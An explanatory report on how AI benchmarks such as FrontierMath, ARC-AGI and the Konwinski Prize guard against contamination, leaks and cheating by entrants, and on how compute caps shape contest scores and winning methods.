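In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Its makers advertised the problems' secrecy as protection against contamination. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

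Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch acknowledged it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 announcement. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. A company may have an honest use for such problems, since it needs hard questions to measure its own progress. But access can inflate a score even if the company never trains on the problems. Researchers who can run the test whenever they like may try several versions of a model, or several ways of prompting it, and announce the best result. They also learn which branches of mathematics come up. Competitors without access can do neither, so the company's score isn't comparable with theirs, even if it is honest.

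Epoch responded with a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch could then check whether OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions the company had, which would suggest that access to the solutions had inflated their scores. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with the 25% announced earlier. This gap is weaker evidence of an unfair advantage than it would otherwise be, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computation and an earlier selection of problems.

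A cleaner comparison came in January 2026, on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch had held out and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. With groups this small, chance differences of about 13 percentage points are normal, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage from access, but a large one is very unlikely.

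ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from AI companies. It publishes a list of its donors, gives them no access to hidden puzzles, and requires board members and staff with a stake in a company to stay out of decisions about testing that company. The FrontierMath affair did the most harm because the public and the problem-writers learned of the arrangement so late, and these rules address that problem.

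### Answers smuggled in by an entrant

Entrants can also cheat, and running their programs offline does not always stop them. In 2019 the Malaysian pet-adoption website PetFinder.my held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly an animal would be adopted. It was a code competition with a hidden test set, but the animals in that set had adverts on a public website. The winning team collected the adverts, worked out the answers, and hid them in a data file that appeared to contain ordinary information about breeds. When the program recognised an animal, it could look up the answer. The team used the stolen answers for only about one animal in ten, so that its score would stay believable.

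Another competitor, Benjamin Minixhofer, discovered the trick months later while helping PetFinder.my deploy the winning program. Without the stolen answers, the team would have finished around 100th. In January 2020 Kaggle took away the win and banned one of the team's members for life.

Publishing the winning code helped here, but only because somebody had a practical reason to read it closely. ARC puzzles are safer from this fraud because their answers are not posted on a website, so somebody would have to leak them. The foundation also inspects the code of outside systems before running them on the semi-private set, looking for programs that would record the puzzles or send them to an unknown service. It may remove the results of anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from further testing.

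### A hidden set unlike the public one

ARC-AGI-3, released in the spring of 2026, was designed partly to counter practice on lookalike tasks. It consists of small games, which ARC Prize calls environments, and players must work out the controls and the goal without instructions. There are 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. Most of the environments are therefore hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about nine public tasks for each task in its private set.

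The bigger change is that the hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics and share few of them with the public set, so practising on a million variations of the 25 public games is poor preparation for the hidden ones. The designers also needed the games to differ from one another. To check this, they compared the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game. If the single program could be at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too similar.

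The designers also addressed the weakness that brute-force search had exposed in ARC-AGI-1. They had automated players press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening level of each game is exempt because it serves as a tutorial, and random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving one of them. This risk had already appeared in a trial contest in the summer of 2025, where the two best entries, which scored 12.58% and 6.71%, both relied on trying as many actions as possible.

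The new set went unsolved for about half a year. At its release, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. By 9 July 2026, the best listed score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two weeks later Opus 5 reached 30.16%. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

Part of this rise may come from training on the new format. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and suggests that annotators could have labelled good and bad moves in similar games so that training could reward the good ones. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Targeted training would produce a large gain on one set of unfamiliar games and little or none on another, but so would a difference in the skills the two sets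 test. The foundation has meanwhile changed how models can keep notes and handle long games, which makes the spring and autumn scores harder to compare.

By November the case for real ability was stronger, because a system drilled on a narrow family of games should fail some of the hidden ones, and a score of 100% means it solved them all. A company could have commissioned thousands of varied games for practice, but once practice covers every kind of small puzzle game, its effect is hard to distinguish from general skill at them.

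### Comparing public and hidden scores

A large gap between a system's public and hidden scores can be a warning sign. The ARC Prize Foundation limits this gap to 3 points for outside teams' scores on ARC-AGI-2. It allows 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public and semi-private sets differ more in difficulty.

The check catches a system built around the public tasks. As a demonstration, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves. It would score almost zero on games it had no recordings for, and the gap between the two scores would show that it was built around the public games.

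ARC-AGI-3 needs a wide band because it has so few public games. If a system's scores on individual games typically varied by 40 points around its average, its averages on the 25 public and 55 semi-private games would differ by more than 15 points about one time in eight by chance. With a band that wide, a ten-point advantage could go unnoticed.

For commercial models, the foundation tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Public scores tend to be higher because developers can train freely on the public tasks. If the semi-private scores start to catch up, the hidden puzzles may have leaked. But the gap also narrows as models improve, because both scores approach 100%. Training on similar puzzles doesn't change the gap because it raises both scores together, and a system that had memorised both sets would pass with a gap of zero.

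### Writing the test after entries close

The Konwinski Prize prevents leaks by using test questions that do not exist yet when teams submit their systems. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, launched it in December 2024 and offered $1 million for the first open system to score 90%. It follows the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a program receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench itself uses old bugs whose fixes are on the public internet, which models train on.

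First-round teams had to submit their programs by 12 March 2025. The organisers then collected bugs reported after that date and ran the frozen programs on them, offline and on Kaggle's hardware. In July they announced the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, who received $50,000 for solving 7.5% of the bugs. The best systems at that time scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, and 34% on the full benchmark.

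Other differences between the two tests may have contributed to the gap in scores, so it doesn't show how much of the SWE-bench scores came from memory. The contest's hardware favoured small open models, while the leaders on SWE-bench were large commercial systems. Human reviewers had also screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to make sure a programmer could solve them from the description. Konwinski was unsure whether contamination explained the gap or whether the fresh bugs were harder. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to run the same programs on old and new bugs under the same limits. Konwinski planned further rounds every few months, which would at least show how entries improve once teams know what the contest is like.

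MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, tests models on problems from mathematics competitions. These competitions publish new problems every year, written by experts who have an interest in making them original. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project runs many models on each competition as soon as its problems appear, with four attempts per problem. The project marks any model released after the competition, because its developers could have trained on the problems.

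They also used the method to look for contamination in an older test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) publishes its human participants' results, which show how much the exam's difficulty changes from year to year. After allowing for that change, most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would suggest. The 2024 problems, unlike the new 2025 ones, had been online for a year.

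A newly written problem can still closely resemble an old one. Soon after the 2025 examination, people found close matches for several of its questions on old web pages. The question writers had presumably arrived at them independently, since the supply of neat facts about whole numbers is limited. Writing the test late doesn't prevent these matches, or similarities to past problems in general. A team that trains its model on every past bug or olympiad is well prepared for the next one, and for software repair that may be the desired result.

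### The price of a new test

Each renewal breaks the line of scores. These four models have results on all three versions of ARC:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

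The models rank in exactly the opposite order on ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2. The later models had more time to adapt to the new format, which may fully explain the reversal. Whatever the reason, no formula could convert scores on one version into scores on the other. Testing the same models on both, as ARC Prize does, is about the best an organiser can do.

Even with an unchanged format, a new set may be easier or harder than the one it replaces. The rebuilt ImageNet test is one example, and ARC-AGI-3 is another. In April 2026, ARC-AGI-3's designers described the public games as clearly easier than the hidden ones. In its current testing policy, however, the foundation expects systems to score higher on the semi-private games. If the people who built both sets can change their minds about which is harder, a difference of a few points between one year's test and the next means little.

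Code competitions can correct for this in a way other tests can't, because the organiser keeps every program and can run last year's winner on this year's problems. If the old program's score drops from 24% to 18%, the new problems are harder for it, and the organiser can interpret the new entries' scores accordingly. With commercial models, this works only as long as the company keeps the old version running.

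Making a new test set also costs money. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small game studio and invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco three days a week, where 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Each person received $115 to $140 per session and $5 for every game solved. If everyone came once, the attendance fees alone came to between $56,000 and $68,000, and the studio's wages must have cost far more. Only 135 games, about a third of the candidates, ended up in the three sets.

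Epoch covered a similar cost for FrontierMath by taking money from a company whose models it tested. MathArena and the Konwinski Prize get their problems almost free, because olympiad committees and software users produce them anyway, but they can only use what those people produce. Each year's AIME has two papers of 15 questions, and on those 30 questions the score of a model that would solve half of all such problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Four attempts at each question reduce the error from the model's own inconsistency, but not the error from having so few questions.

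## What does a compute cap limit, and how much does it lower scores?

Many AI systems score higher when they have more time or more chips, so prize competitions also limit the computation an entry may use. Without a limit, an entrant could win by outspending everyone else, even on a fresh hidden test set.

One reason to cap compute is the cost of running the entries. ARC Prize valued a full run in its 2025 contest at about $50. If all 15,154 entries had used their full allowance, the runs would have cost about $760,000, more than the $700,000 grand prize. The real figure was lower because many entries crash or finish early. A cap also gives a student some chance against a company with a data centre, and it ensures that other people can afford to run the winning program. ARC Prize has a further reason, which is that Chollet defines intelligence partly as efficiency in learning new skills.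 On that view, a program that needs thousands of dollars to solve a puzzle is less impressive than one that needs a few cents.

### Twelve chip-minutes a puzzle

In 2025, ARC Prize gave each entry up to twelve hours on four Nvidia L4s, modest data-centre chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A run covers 240 hidden tasks, so the 48 chip-hours allow an average of 12 chip-minutes per task, or three minutes on all four chips. At $50 a run, each task costs about $0.21, and ARC Prize reports $0.20 per task for the winning entry.

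Other ARC Prize pages describe the limit differently. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 each, which leaves out the other 120 tasks in the same run. The 2025 rules also capped a grand-prize winner's spending at roughly $2.50 a task. This cap was about twelve times what the hardware allowed, so it could not have excluded anyone.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) calculates how many tokens (word fragments) this budget allows Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters. On the contest's four chips, the model produces about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test grids, so each grid gets about 62,000 tokens. When allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the model used about 51,000 on average. The cap therefore allows one attempt of that length per grid but not two,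 even though the rules accept two answers.

Starting the software also uses time. In one early set-up with a larger model, the program took 68 minutes to load before it could begin the first puzzle, nearly a tenth of the time allowed.

The hardware also restricts the size of the model, although no rule limits it. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, which would need about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four chips have only 96 gigabytes in total. Memory must also hold the model's working record of every puzzle in progress, so a model that barely fits can work on only a few puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh had this problem with a version of the same model compressed to about four bits per parameter. It could handle only 13 to 19 requests at a time, which left much of the chips' capacity idle.

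The limits differ between contests:

| Contest | Hardware for one run | Hours | Hidden problems per run | Machine time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024 | Half the 2025 compute | 12 | 100 | 7.2 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 and 2026 | Four L4s | 12 | 240 | 3 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 9 | Up to 110 games | About 5 minutes |
| Second Olympiad progress prize | Four L4s | 5 | 50 | 6 minutes |
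| Third Olympiad progress prize | One H100 | 5 | 50 | 6 minutes |

ARC Prize advertised the 2025 limit as double that of 2024, but the number of tasks in a run rose from 100 to 240, so each task got slightly less computation. In the Olympiad contests, the time per problem stayed the same between the second and third rounds, but the hardware changed from four L4s to a single H100, which in theory runs a language model two to three times as fast.

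### Limits on money, hours and moves

A spending cap lets teams choose their own hardware and model. ARC Prize uses one for outside teams that want a verified score without entering the prize contest. These teams may spend up to $10,000 on a run and call commercial models over the internet. At the contest's prices, $10,000 would pay for 200 full runs on the four-chip machine.

These teams must also finish within twelve hours, but this does little to limit computation because the program may rent other companies' computers. A team that needs ten times as much computing can rent ten times as many machines.

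A money cap also depends on prices, which AI companies set. ARC Prize calculates costs from published retail rates, so a company could bring an expensive model under the limit by cutting its price. When prices fall across the industry, the same $10,000 buys more computation. A hardware cap is steadier, although better software can still do more with the same chips.

ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes a program for using more moves than people do to finish a level. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a program that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. A program can compute for as long as its hardware budget allows before each move, but using trial and error instead can lower its score.

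### Training that entrants inherit

All these limits apply to the computation a program uses during the test. Most prizes don't limit the computation used to train the model beforehand. ARC Prize states this in its policy for outside teams, and contest entrants may start from any suitable open-weight model, so they benefit from training that someone else paid for.

A common rule of thumb gives a sense of scale:

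training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on ten trillion tokens, a modest amount for a recent model, training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Four L4s running at full theoretical speed for twelve hours perform about 2 × 10¹⁹. On these assumptions, training the model, which the entrant gets for free, took nearly 80,000 times as many operations as the contest allows.

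Tufa Labs won a milestone prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a program built on a Qwen model. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to the model's ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools made the results worse.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments support the same conclusion. They tested three models on identical hardware. The small model behind the 2025 winning entry averaged 33.06% on the semi-private tasks after they improved it. Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.03%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder also used, achieved their best score, 56.67%. Inherited training probably accounts for much of the difference. It does not account for all of it, because they adapted the software separately for each model.

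A few contests do limit training. The LLM Efficiency Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, gave entrants one graphics processor for 24 hours to adapt an existing open model. The limit did not count the computing already used to train that model. BabyLM, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, rules out starting from an ordinary pretrained model, because entrants in its main track may use at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by the age of thirteen. Its early rounds limited only the text, so teams could train on the same words as many times as their computing power allowed.

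Another approach is to restrict which base models entrants can use. In June 2026, the AIMO Prize announced a contest open only to base models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, with experts grading proofs of six olympiad-style problems (AIMO Prize, 2026). The makers of these models publish their training data as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what the models learned from and, for instance, whether it included a test problem. The restriction doesn't make the inherited training equal, because the models differ in size and quality.

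Some ARC programs rely on almost no earlier training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming chip. The 67 cents covers both training the model and producing its answers. OpenAI's released o3 model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, after a far more expensive training process. The two scores are not directly comparable because Vakde's comes from the easier public tasks, but a cap on total computation would allow only Vakde's program to enter.

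On the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Vakde's model scored 7%. The best 2026 result of this kind in ARC Prize's contest was 35.69% on the public leaderboard, from a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Frieder's entry, which used a pretrained model, scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. A ban on pretrained models would evidently have lowered the top scores a great deal, but the size of the drop is hard to estimate because the strongest teams had no reason to try working without them.

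### How the choice of cap can choose the winner

Programs gain different amounts from extra computation. Suppose two programs have these scores, in per cent, when they may spend c dollars on each task:

Program A: 20 + 5 · log₁₀(c / 0.01)

Program B: 5 + 15 · log₁₀(c / 0.01)

System A might be a quick search through simple grid operations, and system B a language model that needs time to generate its reasoning. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to A's score and 15 to B's. The two systems score the same at about $0.32 a task.

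| Spending per task | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| $0.42 | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| $2.50 | 32.0% | 41.0% |

These amounts come from three descriptions of ARC Prize's 2025 limit. Program A wins under the budget that the contest imposed, and B wins under the other two, so which program is best depends on the budget.

The size of the cap can change which program wins. Case and Danger wrote a search program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. If the cap were $0.0001 per task, this program would probably win, because a large language model could do very little reasoning for that price. At $0.20 per task, the 2025 winner's score of 24.03% is clearly better.

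Nguyen and Trinh found that letting the same model use more tokens per attempt raised its score when there was no time limit but lowered it under the contest's twelve-hour limit. On the public tasks, with no time limit, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens per grid scored 49.86%, and allowing 88,000 tokens for one of the attempts raised this to 53.33%. On the contest machine, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens scored 26.81%, while two of up to 88,000 scored 18.89% because the longer attempts used up the twelve hours and left many hidden grids unanswered.

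When the researchers repeated runs of a different model, the scores typically varied by about 2 points. The gain of 3.5 points without a limit could therefore be luck, but the loss of 8 points under the cap is less likely to be. A team that chose its settings on a faster machine with no deadline could easily have picked the worse option for the contest.

### One model with and without a time limit

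The cleanest way to measure how much a cap lowers scores is to run the same model with and without it. In ARC Prize's own test, which had no twelve-hour limit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on the semi-private tasks at $0.45 a task. Nguyen and Trinh's first version under the contest's limits scored 26.81% on the same tasks, so the cap seemed to lower the score by nearly 16 points.

They then recovered all of the lost score with three changes. First, they changed the software to stop the model's reasoning at the token limit without sending a second request, which let it complete 38% more attempts per hour. Second, they started a long attempt on every grid before giving any grid a second one. Third, they had the model write a small program after each answer and checked that program on the puzzle's examples, which used only 4.5% of the tokens and gave a more reliable second answer. The final version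 scored 44.03%, slightly above ARC Prize's result without the limit.

The final version also used a model they had trained further on its own correct solutions. The extra training probably contributed little. In a test at equal reasoning length, the further-trained model solved 63 of 172 grids and the original solved 57, a difference chance could easily produce.

The cap may still have lowered the score. ARC Prize tested the plain model, without the scheduling and the checking programs. When Nguyen and Trinh gave the original model a checking program after each attempt and no time limit, it scored 54.03% on the public tasks. The remaining gap of 10 points may be closer to the cap's real effect, although the tasks and the hardware were also different. Much of the drop in score that appears to come from a cap can come from using the hardware badly, and a team can't know how much until somebody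 finds a better method.

Lowering the model's reasoning setting had a larger effect. In ARC Prize's tests, again without a time limit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% at a very high setting and 22.8% at the low one.

### What extra computation bought o3-preview

The best-known uncapped result came in December 2024, when OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3-preview, an early version of its o3 reasoning model. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 within the public leaderboard's limits, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

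The score rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. The model was already near the top of the scale, so the total gain roughly halved the share of tasks it failed, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse, scoring 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The drop can't be attributed to compute alone. OpenAI confirmed that the released version used less compute, but also that it was a different model, adjusted for use in a chat product. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC.

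A reported score can depend heavily on how the tester counts unanswered tasks. At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks before requests failed or timed out, and it got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first. If it had marked the missing answers as wrong, as it does in other cases, the score would have been about 30%, below the score at the low setting.

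The organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize made a similar comparison in 2025 using the 50 leaderboard problems from their second progress prize. OpenAI's o3-preview solved more than 40 of them even at its lowest compute setting. The two leading contest entries had solved about two thirds of the problems on four L4 GPUs, and they gained little when the organisers reran them on eight H100s.

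So the time limit did not hold back those two finished programs. But the teams had designed them for four L4s, around small models that would run quickly on that hardware. With eight H100s from the start, the teams would have chosen larger models, so rerunning a finished entry on better hardware underestimates how much a cap lowers scores.

### Poetiq's expensive harness

Late in 2025, ARC Prize verified a harness by Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The harness has the model write code for each puzzle, run it and repair the errors. This raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task, so a run on 120 tasks would have cost about $3,720 instead of $97.

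The score rose by 23 points for 38 times the money, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Part of this gain came from the harness's design, so the figures do not show what spending 38 times as much on plain attempts would achieve. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 a task, so the price of a given score depends a good deal on the model.

Gemini alone scored 7 points higher than that year's prize winner, whose score came from the private set, at four times the cost. Poetiq's system scored 30 points higher at about 150 times the cost. In the winter of 2025, the winner, which ran under the contest's cap, was therefore about 30 points behind the best verified systems. Some of the gap would have remained even with unlimited hardware, because the contest also excluded commercial models.

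These prices changed within weeks. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq scored about 75% in December with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a task. That score is on the public tasks, but the price had still fallen by about three quarters.

A high cost per task also doesn't prove that the task needed that much computation. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize also found that o3 used more tokens at its high setting than at medium to reach the same answers. A strict cap removes some of this waste, and a program that stops early on easy puzzles can use the saved compute on hard ones.

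### When a thousand times the budget barely helped

In 2024, a larger compute budget made almost no difference to the winning score. Alongside its contest, ARC Prize (2024) ran a public track that allowed the leading commercial models and about 1,000 times the compute. Jeremy Berman won the public track with 53.6%. The ARChitects won the capped contest with 53.5%, although MindsAI, which withheld its code, scored 55.5%.

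Scores from the public track and the contest are only roughly comparable. The public track used the semi-private set and the contest used the private set, and ARC Prize suspected that the two sets were not equally difficult. Each had only about 100 tasks, so differences of several points could be luck. The public track also paid no prizes and probably attracted less effort. Still, if money had been the main obstacle, a budget advantage of that size should have led to noticeably higher scores.

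The commercial models available at that point could not make good use of the large budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14% of the tasks in a single attempt, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 18%. To score higher, entrants had to have a model write many candidate programs and keep the ones that worked. The capped teams instead adjusted their models on each puzzle's examples during the test, a method that suited small models better. The large budget became valuable later the same month with o3-preview, which could use it and scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, more than 20 points above Berman's entry.

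### How long capped entries took to catch up

The cap on ARC-AGI-2 delayed success by several months. IntuitionLabs's table of reported scores lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% in February 2026, about half a task short of the 85% threshold. By mid-June the table also included systems from Imbue and Confluence Lab, which build on other firms' models, at 95.1% and 97.9%. Some of these scores may come from public tasks. On the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize's results show GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July.

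The deadline for capped entries was 2 November, according to ARC Prize's timetable, and four of them passed 85% on the private set. That deadline was just under four months after GPT-5.6 and between eight and nine months after Deep Think's near miss. These figures are upper limits on the delay from each starting point, because a capped team may have passed the threshold well before the deadline.

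The winning score rose by 67 points in a year, to 91.25%, on unchanged hardware. The gain came from better open-weight models and better ways of running them. In its January 2026 report on the previous contest, ARC Prize described accuracy on this format as mainly an engineering problem, but argued that efficiency still needed fundamental science and new ideas. Ten months later, four teams had reached the target for about $0.20 a task. Frieder attributes the entry's performance to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive component. That sounds more like engineering, although the makers of the Qwen models may have contributed new ideas.

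By the end of 2026, the best capped entry scored within about a point of GPT-5.6. This gap is weak evidence of how much a cap lowers scores in general, because both scores were near the top of the scale and came from different hidden sets.

The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026. Tufa Labs won the capped contest with 72.56%. Without a cap, the best score was 81.2% under ARC Prize's standard test conditions and 100% under conditions that let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Researchers rarely compare capped and uncapped systems on the same games. For example, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* has one column for capped programs on the hidden games and another for uncapped commercial models on the public games.

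### The $10,000 limit and GPT-6 Astra

Even uncapped tests of commercial models are supposed to have a spending limit. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the limit is $10,000 a run, and no semi-private run can exceed it. In July 2026, ARC Prize also promised on its leaderboard page to show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded this limit in every run that ARC Prize published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve results from September 2026, for six reasoning settings under two sets of test conditions. The runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

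Donated credits may have reduced what the foundation paid, but the policy counts costs at retail prices, so a donation should not bring a run under the limit. The policy refers to the Astra results, so ARC Prize revised it after those runs and kept the $10,000 rule. Most likely, the rule dates from the grid puzzles, where $10,000 allows $83 a task, and the foundation chose to publish an important result rather than enforce the limit. The games need many more requests to the model than the puzzles. In the best run under standard conditions, Astra cost about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

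Scores did not rise with spending. Under standard conditions, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting for $26,098, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off for $49,791. A model that plans badly probably makes more moves, and each move requires another request. A limit of $30,000 would have allowed the best of the six standard runs and excluded the other five.

Enforcing the published limit would have changed the result much more. If ARC Prize had stopped the best standard run at $10,000 and marked the unfinished games as failures, then, assuming all games cost the same, Astra would have completed about 21 of the 55 games and scored about 24% instead of 62.7%.

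## Which methods win under a compute cap?

A capped program has about three minutes of machine time for each puzzle, too little to try every possible rule. Winning teams have had to decide how much work to do before the run and how much to do during it. In 2020 the winner did nearly all the preparation by hand. By 2026 at least one leading entry was running a large language model on the contest's machine that wrote and tested its own programs.

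### Searching through hand-written operations

Johan Sonder Wind, who competed as icecuber, won the 2020 ARC contest with a score of about 20%. His program searched by brute force through chains of grid operations, drawn from a set of more than a hundred that he had written by hand. It was not trained on data, so all its information about ARC came from what Wind had coded into it.

This kind of search slows down quickly as rules get longer. With 100 operations, there are 100 million chains of four steps and 10 billion chains of five. At a million chains a second, a computer would need nearly three hours to check all the five-step chains for a single puzzle.

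*ARC-AGI-2* reports that Wind's program scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, which is about two tasks out of 120. The drop exaggerates the method's weakness because the organiser had removed tasks that the 2020 programs could solve. The approach won again in 2022, when Michael Hodel took first place in ARCathon, a contest on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, by searching over operations he had written by hand. No program of this kind has won since the ARC Prize began in 2024.

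### Training on the puzzle itself

The method that took over was test-time training, which means adjusting a model's weights during the test, on the examples that come with each puzzle. Jack Cole, of the MindsAI team, pioneered it on ARC, and a team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with it. A typical version works like this on a puzzle with three example pairs:

1. Hide the output of one example pair and treat the other two pairs as the examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
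2. Make many variants of each practice puzzle by rotating or mirroring all its grids, swapping the colours consistently, or changing the order of the examples.
3. Train the model briefly on these variants. To save time and memory, change only a small set of added weights and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the adjusted model answer the real test input, then throw the added weights away and start on the next puzzle.

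Multiplying three practice puzzles by two orders for the remaining examples, eight rotations and reflections, and 3,628,800 permutations of ten colours gives about 174 million variants. They hold far less information than that number suggests, since they all come from the same three pairs. Their main use is to stop the model from tying the rule to a particular colour or direction.

The ARChitects used the same transformations to choose between answers. Their program collected the grids that the model considered reasonably likely, and then scored each one from several points of view:

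score(y) = Π P( a(y) | a(task) )

Here y is a candidate grid, a is one of the rotations, reflections or recolourings, and P is the probability the model assigns to the transformed answer given the transformed puzzle. The score is the product of these probabilities.

Suppose one candidate answer gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 from four views, and another gets 0.8, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.6. The second has the higher average, but the first has the higher product, 0.040 against 0.017. A correct answer should still look right from a rotated view, so a candidate that gets a very low probability from one view is suspect.

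According to ARC Prize, the best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The top-scoring team withheld its code, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. They started from an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA language model and trained it further on artificial ARC puzzles before the contest run.

Test-time training does not need a language model. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. They trained an image model from scratch on ARC data alone, adapted it to each new puzzle at test time, and solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1. That score comes from public tasks, so it doesn't prove that the image model was better than the ARChitects' program, but it suggests that much of the 2024 gains came from adapting to each puzzle rather than from pretraining on text. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for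 ARC* (2026) concludes from a controlled comparison of Hu and colleagues' model with another small system that the amount of training still matters, both before and during the test.

At first, the method solved almost none of the harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the ARChitects' 2024 program scored 56.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2, and treats scores below 5% on the newer set as noise.

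### Practice puzzles made in advance

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA engineers, won in 2025 with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. They kept ARChitects-style test-time training but used a smaller model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Their main addition was about 100,000 new practice puzzles.

Larger open-weight models produced these puzzles in stages before the contest run. A model described the ideas behind existing puzzles and combined them into descriptions of harder ones. It then wrote one program to draw the input grids and several to work out the outputs. The team kept a puzzle if the independently written output programs agreed, because it was then probably sound. According to NVIDIA, the final model then only had to recognise and adapt patterns instead of carrying out a full search for a program.

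NVARC's approach is probably the most effective way around a run-time cap. NVARC used large models to do the slow reasoning in advance, with no limit on hardware, and then used training to transfer some of the results to a model small enough for the contest. The $0.20 per task that ARC Prize reports for the winning entry excludes the cost of this earlier work.

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach with a much smaller model (about 200 million parameters). The public puzzles were too few to train even this model directly, so the team generated more than 2.3 million artificial ones. They used fixed procedures rather than asking a language model for ideas. These procedures included symmetries, paths traced across a grid, and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours.

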